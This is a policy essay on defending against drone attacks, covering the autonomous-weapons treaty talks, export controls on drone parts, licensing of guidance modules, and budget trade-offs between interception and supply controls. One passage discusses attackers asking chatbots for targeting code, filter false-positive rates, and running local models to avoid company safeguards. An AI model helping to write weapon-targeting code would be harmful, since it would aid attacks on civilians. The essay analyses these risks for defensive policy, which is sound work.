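The best-known argument for banning autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, palm-sized drones recognize the faces of their victims, who include politicians and students, and kill them with small explosive charges. Russell warns at the end that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

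Russell's main concern is scale. An attack with 1,000 piloted drones needs close to 1,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse or go to the police. If software chooses the targets, a few people can launch all 1,000. The number of deaths then depends on how many drones the attackers can afford rather than how many people will help them.

Supporters of a treaty want to keep arms companies from making so many of these weapons that terrorists can buy or steal them. A treaty wouldn't bind the terrorists themselves, and its supporters don't expect it to. In 2015, Russell and many other AI researchers signed an open letter that compared the danger to the spread of Kalashnikov rifles.

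Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, disputed the film's assumptions in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He didn't expect governments to mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, and he thought governments would find defenses and could keep such weapons from terrorists. Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since supported each side in part. Two armies have mass-produced small drones with guidance software, sooner than many skeptics expected. But nets, guns and interceptors stop a large share of drones, whereas the people in the film had almost no protection. Terrorists haven't yet launched an attack on the scale of those in the film.

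Russell's argument about supply seems to me​​ the stronger part of the case, because it doesn't depend on drones being unstoppable.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition was already threatening the expert talks in September.

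The convention's review conference met in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the account's main points match the ABC News report.

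Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative wording as disputed. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

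The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could see it as falling short. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

A city planning its defenses will therefore have no binding rules from these talks before 2028, and quite possibly none then. Countries that want a treaty could write one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

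### Objections to a ban

The first difficulty is that countries at war won't give up a weapon that works. Ukraine is trying to put AI on every frontline drone, and Russia wouldn't even accept the word "negotiate." Countries that have already joined a ban may also leave it when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

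Inspectors would also have trouble checking compliance. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and the difference may be a single setting that a crew can change after the inspection. Chemical weapons inspectors can at least visit plants and count containers. Governments could require drones to record who approved each strike, but a government could falsify the record.

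The most important objection for civilian protection is that a broad ban on the code would also restrict interceptor crews and rescuers who use software to find people by their body heat. One of Ukraine's two data platforms for training military AI focuses on intercepting aerial targets. If a ban delayed interceptors by a year but attackers used free software anyway, civilians would be worse off.

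A treaty could avoid much of this problem by regulating what the weapon attacks rather than its code. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. Such a rule could still allow interceptors that attack only other drones. It could also allow most terminal guidance, because a person picks the target. These allowances make the proposal more acceptable to armies, but every army could still buy the technology most likely to reach a small group.

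### Narrower limits

A finished autonomy module saves a group the difficult job of making the software work reliably. Governments could require makers to sell only to licensed buyers, record each serial number and report any modules that go missing. They could also license interceptor crews and rescue teams, so the rule wouldn't keep modules from people who protect civilians.

Some modules would still go missing. If armies used a million a year and lost one in 10,000, they would lose 100 a year, enough for several attacks. Makers could reduce the danger by encrypting the software and requiring a new code every few months, so a stolen module would stop working when its code expired. Armies would reasonably worry that a failed renewal could ground their own drones. It would be safer to try this first on modules kept in storage or sold abroad than on those at the front.

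**General AI models.** Someone who can't get a module might ask a chatbot to write targeting code. Several large AI companies forbid using their models to develop weapons. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess serious risks, but it has no specific rule on targeting code.

Refusing an open request for help with a weapon does almost no harm to legitimate users. Most requests would be harder to judge, because a drone that films a cyclist has to follow a moving person, and its programmer asks the same questions as an attacker who hides the purpose. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask for help with drone tracking and ten of them plan an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,009 alerts, with about one real attacker for every 112 alerts. An alert would be enough reason for a company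 to ask a follow-up question, but a poor basis for calling the police. Attackers could also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no company sees the request.

Export controls haven't kept Nvidia computers out of Russian drones, and they would be even less effective against a group that needs only five. Millions of people already own phones with enough computing power to recognize objects.

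If a government can enforce only one of these limits, it should choose the one on modules, because AI companies can refuse obviously harmful requests without a law.

### How to tell whether a limit delays an attacker

Nobody has published evidence that any of these limits has delayed a non-state attacker. Earlier plots lacked terminal guidance, but the plotters may never have tried to get it, so its absence doesn't show that the limits delayed them.

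Court files would be more informative. The limit on modules would be working if several defendants had looked for one, failed to get it and gone back to flying by hand, but not if they had built a substitute from free software in a few weeks. Police could also track black-market prices. If a module that costs $50 to $100 from the maker sells there for $5,000, it is evidently scarce. A black-market price of $150 would suggest that modules are still easy to get.

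Plots are so rare that these signs would take years to accumulate. Even if investigators found no terminal guidance in ten new plots, the true share of plots using it could be as high as 26 percent.

A government could learn more quickly from a controlled trial in which small teams of technicians try to make an unarmed drone keep a marked car in view after losing its radio link. Some teams would get a finished module, some would have only free software, and some would have free software and an AI model, with or without its usual safeguards. The organizers would measure how many weeks each team needed and keep the technical details private.

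Licensing modules would give defenders useful time if teams without a module took six months longer than teams with one. If the difference was a week, the government should drop the idea. The same comparison would show whether an AI model's safeguards slow anyone down or whether free software already makes them irrelevant.

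## Dividing a budget between defenses and controls

The cost of defending sites grows with the number of sites, while a central control costs about the same however many it covers. Controls therefore cost less per site in a large country, but they protect nobody from an attacker who can get around them. How best to divide the budget depends mainly on who the attacker is.

### Many sites and an attacker who chooses

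A concrete shell for one transformer costs roughly $2 million, so covering 100 transformers costs $200 million and covering 1,000 costs $2 billion. An office that licenses exports of drone engines needs about the same staff whether it is protecting 100 transformers or 1,000. But if engines get past the export controls, all 1,000 transformers are exposed at once, rather than just one as when a shell fails.

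Powell (2007) models this difference in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*. In the basic case, money spent on one site protects only that site. Powell then lets the defender also fund border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, weigh the same choice for natural disasters as well as attacks. Disasters matter to the budget because a spare transformer, unlike an export control, is also useful after an ice storm.

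Some defenses, such as a national radar network or a police tip line, also cover many sites and protect towns that never paid for them, as controls on drone engines do. Officials comparing costs should therefore consider how many sites a measure covers before they consider whether it is a defense or a control.

Protecting one site can also send the attacker to another. A classroom game in the University of Chicago's *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019) illustrates this. A defender divides 100 points among four targets, which the defender values at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each point lowers an attack's chance of success at that target by one percentage point. The attacker sees the division and then picks one target. The table gives the expected loss if the attacker picks the easiest target, as in the game, and if the attacker tries to do the most damage.

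| Points on the targets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Loss if the attacker takes the easiest target | Loss if the attacker wants the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 2.00 on average | 3.00 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.88 on average | 3.00 |
| 22, 26, 26, 26 | 0.78 | 2.96 |
| 0, 8, 38, 54 | 1.00 | 1.86 |

Spending the whole budget on the most valuable target shifts the attack to another target. Defending the least valuable target slightly less than the rest works very well against an attacker who picks the easiest target, but very badly against one who wants to do damage. A defender who doesn't know which kind to expect should prefer the allocation in the last row, which concentrates on the valuable targets and leaves the least valuable one undefended.

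Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reached similar conclusions with a more general model. The defender in their model sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended, and sometimes prefers a location to stay vulnerable even when fixing it would cost nothing. This would be politically hard to explain to the town concerned, but it is a good reason not to give every town the same grant. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, suggest reducing the guesswork by using experts' partial rankings of targets to estimate what attackers want.

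Suppose there are 40 targets instead of four. An even split gives each one 2.5 points, so the defender's 100 points cut the attacker's chance of success by 2.5 percent instead of 25. A control that kept a quarter of attackers from getting a drone would cut losses by 25 percent in both cases, and the defender wouldn't have to guess which target would be attacked.

### Why towns shouldn't decide alone

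Bier (2007), in a single-author paper also called *Choosing What to Protect*, describes displacement as a harm that each protected site does to the others. A town that puts concrete around its substation makes the next town's substation a more attractive target. If every town decides alone, they may all buy concrete partly to avoid being the easiest target, and end up little safer relative to one another. Radar and interceptor crews posted on the approaches have the opposite effect, because they also protect the next town along the drone's route. Towns that decide alone will therefore probably spend too much on concrete and too little on radar.

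Bier and her colleagues find that the defender does better with central allocation. This complicates Vitalik Buterin's case for defenses that many people control, but the two can coexist. A ministry can decide which sites get money while local owners and crews build and run the protection. Ukraine's company air defense teams already work in roughly this way under Air Force command.

In the same model, the defender does better by announcing where the defenses are, since visible protection steers attackers away. But Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, points out that an attacker who sees heavy spending on one site may infer that it was weak. A grid company can partly avoid this problem by protecting every transformer of the same type in the same way, so that new concrete at one substation reveals little about how vulnerable that site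 was.

These models describe an attack by a small group better than one by a state. Their attacker usually picks one target, but an attacker with enough drones can strike both a protected substation and an unprotected one. Russia hit Ukrainian energy sites 227 times in October. Hausken's *Choosing what to protect* is closer to that situation, because it gives the attacker a budget and lets the cost of an attack vary between assets.

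### A price rise compared with better interception

Controls and interception can be compared by how much each raises the attacker's cost per target hit. Suppose a Shahed costs $35,000 and controlled parts make up 40 percent of that. Suppose also that controls make those parts 72 percent more expensive, as Korhonen and Simola's price data suggest. The parts then cost about $24,000 instead of $14,000, and the drone costs about $45,000. At a 90 percent interception rate, each hit costs Russia about $450,000 instead of $350,000.

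The drone's price has risen by a factor of 1.288, so the interception rate that would have had the same effect is

1 − (0.10 ÷ 1.288) ≈ 92.2 percent.

By this measure, stopping two more drones in every hundred is worth about as much as the whole markup.

The 40 percent is a guess. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) points out that none of the public estimates of the Shahed's price seems to rest on a breakdown of an Iranian drone's parts. The engine is the only large item with a published price. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* cites $12,000 to $17,000 for the German engine that Iran copied, and $13,580 for the copy, as advertised by a Chinese company. The copy's price is 39 percent of the cost of a $35,000 drone and 28 percent of the cost of a $48,800 one. Militarnyi's *The cost of Shahed-136 for Russia has been reported* gives $48,800 as the production cost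 that leaked documents projected for Russia. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* gives the same figure, but it may well come from the same leak.

Adding electronics would raise the controlled share above 40 percent if Russia bought every engine abroad at the advertised price. A factory that needs thousands surely pays less. The director of Russia's main Shahed plant has also said that the plant makes its own engines from aluminum bars, in which case the share could be much lower. The table changes one assumption at a time.

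| Assumption changed | Drone's price with controls | Cost per hit | Interception rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,100 | $451,000 | 92.2% |
| Controlled parts are 20% of the price | $40,000 | $400,000 | 91.3% |
| Controlled parts are 60% of the price | $50,100 | $501,000 | 93.0% |
| Controls raise part prices by 25% | $38,500 | $385,000 | 90.9% |
| Controls raise part prices by 300% | $77,000 | $770,000 | 95.5% |
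| The drone costs $70,000 without controls | $90,200 | $902,000 | 92.2% |
| Defenders stop 80% | $45,100 | $225,000 | 84.5% |
| Defenders stop 95% | $45,100 | $902,000 | 96.1% |

The markup affects the result most. The table's 300 percent figure is almost certainly too high, because part of Russia's premium on Chinese goods predates the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock also find that the Chinese premium is smallest for chips and for radio and navigation electronics, which drones need. For these parts, the effect of controls is probably nearer the bottom of the range.

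The result may also be too high. CSIS chose its $35,000 figure after the controls had begun, so that figure may already include the markup. If it does, the drone would cost about $29,000 without controls, and controls have raised the cost of each hit by 20 percent, not 29.

Iran's own drones could be far cheaper. Phenomenal World gives two weak estimates: $4,000, from an academic in Tehran who asked around, and $7,000, from a comparison of American and Iranian tractor prices. If either is roughly right, each hit costs Iran $40,000 to $70,000 at 90 percent interception, and a markup on the few imported parts would barely change that. Phenomenal World predicts that interceptor drones will bring only a marginal improvement because interception rates in the Gulf were already near 100 percent. That seems wrong, because going from 98 to 99 percent would halve the number of hits.

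### Cost per hit isn't the number of hits

A markup protects people only if it makes the attacker launch fewer drones. Suppose Russia spends $175 million a month on 5,000 Shaheds, of which 500 hit. If its budget is fixed, the markup reduces this to about 3,880 drones and 388 hits. If Russia instead spends an extra $50 million a month, it can still launch all 5,000, and 500 still hit. Raising interception to 92.2 percent holds hits to 388 whatever Russia spends, provided it launches no more than 5,000 drones.

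The extra $50 million a month comes to $600 million a year, about 5 percent of the $12 billion that Russia reportedly plans to spend on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Russia could probably afford that. It could also send more decoys and fewer Shaheds, which cost more. The most expensive part of a decoy is an engine that sells online for $350 to $500, according to the Kyiv Independent.

The defender would achieve an equivalent gain by stopping 112 more drones a month. At $8,300 each, the interceptors would cost less than $1 million. Even at $100,000 each, a plausible price for stopping a jet, they would cost about $11 million. Radar and crews cost extra, and the last few drones are harder to stop than the average one, but these would have to add tens of millions of dollars before the total reached the $50 million that the markup costs Russia.

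The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American research group, argued that cutting off foreign parts had to become a higher priority because defenders couldn't shoot down every Shahed and had trouble jamming them. That was reasonable in September 2024, before interceptor drones had destroyed any Shaheds. Judging by the numbers, interception is now the better choice against propeller drones, but the institute's argument is still strong for jet drones, because an effective cutoff of their Chinese engines would limit how many Russia could build, however much it spent.

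### What each measure does against each attacker

A price rise matters to a buyer who has to keep buying. In the example above, the markup costs a state $50 million a month. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025) reports that a small armed Ukrainian drone costs $500 or less. At that price, the same markup would add at most $144 for a lone person buying one drone and about $2,900 for a group buying 20.

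The test for a measure against a lone attacker is therefore whether it makes the attack more likely to fail, or the attacker more likely to be in custody beforehand, rather than its cost per hit. The table uses that test for the lone attacker, and both cost and supply for the other two.

| Measure | State, or a militia it arms | Organized group | Lone person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and tips | Warn of a coming wave | Among the best measures | The best measure when someone talks |
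| Radio receivers and a team to find the pilot | Little use | Useful unless the drones fly preset routes | Best first purchase |
| Jamming | Helps interceptor crews, fails as the main defense | Works until terminal guidance takes over | Works on radio-flown drones, with risks to people below |
| Radar, cameras and microphones | Essential | Needed at major sites | Useful at large events |
| Guns and interceptor drones | Essential within range | Worth having only if the group has larger drones | Usually too slow to launch |
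| Nets | Good within FPV range, useless against Shaheds | Good over entrances and exposed equipment | Good over a few fixed weak points |
| Concrete shells | Good for parts that take months to replace | Seldom worth the price | Not worth the price |
| Spares and backup power | Essential | Good | Good, and useful after storms too |
| Controls on engines and long-range autopilots | Raise the price, and cut numbers if the maker's government enforces them | May keep the group from building a Shahed-sized drone | No effect |
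| Controls on small motors, cameras and batteries | Small price rise, with harm to defenders | Some chance of a warning from odd orders | Almost no effect |
| Registration and Remote ID | No effect | Little effect | Help police rule out careless pilots |
| Licenses for guidance modules | No effect on a state that makes its own | Promising but untested | Promising but untested |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Works only on states that join and comply | Indirect and slow | Indirect and slow |

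Controls offer the most per dollar against organized groups, because a group has to make several purchases and find technicians, which gives the police more chances to detect it. This is also the case with the least evidence.

### Where the measures help each other

Export controls raise an attacker's cost per hit more when air defenses intercept more drones. If controls add $10,000 to the cost of each drone and one in ten gets through, they add $100,000 to the cost of each hit. If only one in 20 gets through, they add $200,000.

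Controls, in turn, help defenders by keeping waves small enough for crews to handle. If crews can engage 80 drones a night and 100 arrive, at least 20 get through. Cutting the wave to 90 removes a tenth of the drones but can halve the number that get through.

Controls can also give defenders more time to prepare. *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026) describes companies trying to make their interceptors fast enough to catch the jets. In *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defense committee, said Ukraine can design interceptors to match jets that fly at up to 650 km/h, but that building them cheaply in large numbers is much harder. If a control on engines had cut launches by a quarter for the six months that manufacturers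 said they needed, about 2,100 fewer jets would have got through at September's rate.

Export controls take time to reduce attacks, however. *Ecology of terror defense* compares an attacker's capacity to pollution that has built up in a lake, and argues for reducing both the flow of new capacity and the existing stock. Export controls reduce only the flow. A state that makes and launches 5,000 drones a month and has 10,000 in storage could lose half its production and still keep up that rate for four months. Defenders need enough interceptors to last until the control reduces launches.

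### Where they collide

Tollast (2025), in the RUSI research paper *Drones*, notes that interceptors often use the same motors as other small drones. Some substitutes made outside China cost up to ten times as much. The price increase alone is tolerable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) quotes a defense ministry adviser who puts the average interceptor at up to $3,000. If controlled parts made up 40 percent of that and tripled in price, an interceptor would cost $5,400 and a kill, at a 60 percent success rate, $9,000. If the parts rose tenfold in price, a kill would cost $23,000, still less than the Shahed.

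Delays do more harm than higher prices. One manufacturer in Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* says that routing parts through third countries adds only 1 or 2 percent to the price, and that the waiting is worse. The report also draws on a poll of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, of whom 12 had experienced delays in deliveries from China and 29 still imported parts from there. The institute did the poll with an industry council that wants allied investment, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

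A modest shortage of motors could cancel the benefit of a control. Suppose defenders stop 90 percent of drones and interceptors account for a third of those. If the shortage grounds a tenth of the interceptors and nothing replaces them, the interception rate falls to 87 percent. Each hit then costs Russia about $347,000, slightly less than the $350,000 it paid before the markup.

Ukraine had some protection against this in the spring, when its factories made two to three times as many interceptors as it needed, but it has no such surplus of the new, faster models. Its dependence on China has also fallen. The institute reports that China's share of imported drone parts dropped from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025, though some parts now imported from the EU may have come from China through a middleman. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese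 Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that some essential parts are still hard to replace at the scale and price Ukraine needs.

A state attacker can get around limits on the supply of parts by buying the factory that makes them, an option small defenders lack. The founder of a Ukrainian drone company told researchers that he had been negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese motor factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory itself.

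Rules on where parts come from cause the same trouble as export controls. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reports that Kyiv obtained an EU exemption to buy Chinese drone components. In the United States, component shortages have slowed deliveries from the winners of a Pentagon competition for cheap FPV drones (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). A government that plans to tighten either kind of rule should stockpile interceptor parts first.

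### A decision order for a city

A city can do almost nothing about the supply of drones, so nearly all of its money should go to defense. For a city at peace, a sensible order is:

1. Agree with police, the army and neighboring towns on who may act and who shares data.
2. Buy radio receivers, and train a team to reach pilots quickly.
3. Pay for backup power at the few services that people can't do without, such as hospitals and water pumps.
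4. Add microphones and radar if a state or a militia it arms could reach the city.
5. Buy interceptors last, in small batches, and only if step 4 applies.

The city should use unannounced test flights to decide what to buy next. If test drones on preset routes reach the stadium unnoticed, the city needs radar or cameras more than another radio receiver. If intelligence services report that a militia within range has received one-way attack drones, the city should take steps 4 and 5 before step 2. If the success rate of the city's interceptors halves in a month or two, the attacker has probably changed drones, and the city should stop buying that interceptor model until someone has tested a replacement.

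### A decision order for a site owner

A site owner should plan as if no central control will work, because the owner benefits from these controls without paying for them and can't fix one that fails. The owner should buy gabions, spares and backup power before concrete, which is worth its price only at sites a state could strike.

The owner should revise this plan when a neighbor hardens a similar site, because an unprotected site then becomes a more attractive target. The plan should also change if attackers begin to hit a different kind of equipment, as Russia did when it turned from sheltered transformers to smaller substations. If delivery times for transformers grow longer, a spare transformer becomes a better purchase than more concrete.

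### A decision order for a national government

Only a national government can shift money between defenses and controls. It can begin by asking each department what it would cost to cut the expected damage by a tenth, whether through fewer launches, more interceptions or less damage per hit. The estimates will be rough, but a department that can't give one probably shouldn't get the next budget increase.

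Intelligence, shared radar and clear legal authority should be funded first because they cover every site. A country within range of a hostile state should fund interceptor crews next. Every country should then protect the few sites whose loss would hurt the most people, chosen from a single national list. Controls on engines, long-range autopilots and finished guidance modules should be funded last, after the reserve of interceptor parts, but only because they need so little money. Officials can start drafting them at once. A treaty is worth pursuing, but governments shouldn't cut other spending because of it before it binds any country.

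| Sign | What the government should change |
|---|---|
| Wreckage contains engines made well after a control began | Press the exporting country, and plan for the attacker's full output in the meantime |
| Interceptor makers wait weeks for controlled parts | Release the reserve and fast-track their licenses |
| The interception rate falls for two months running | Pay for a new interceptor design before buying more of the old one |
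| Strikes move to sites without shelters | Buy spares and repair crews instead of more concrete |
| Police find a guidance module in a domestic plot | Trace its serial number, and add radar where sites rely on radio detection |
| The attacker's launches fall, but so do its purchases of every other weapon | Credit the attacker's budget, not the control, and keep the defenses |
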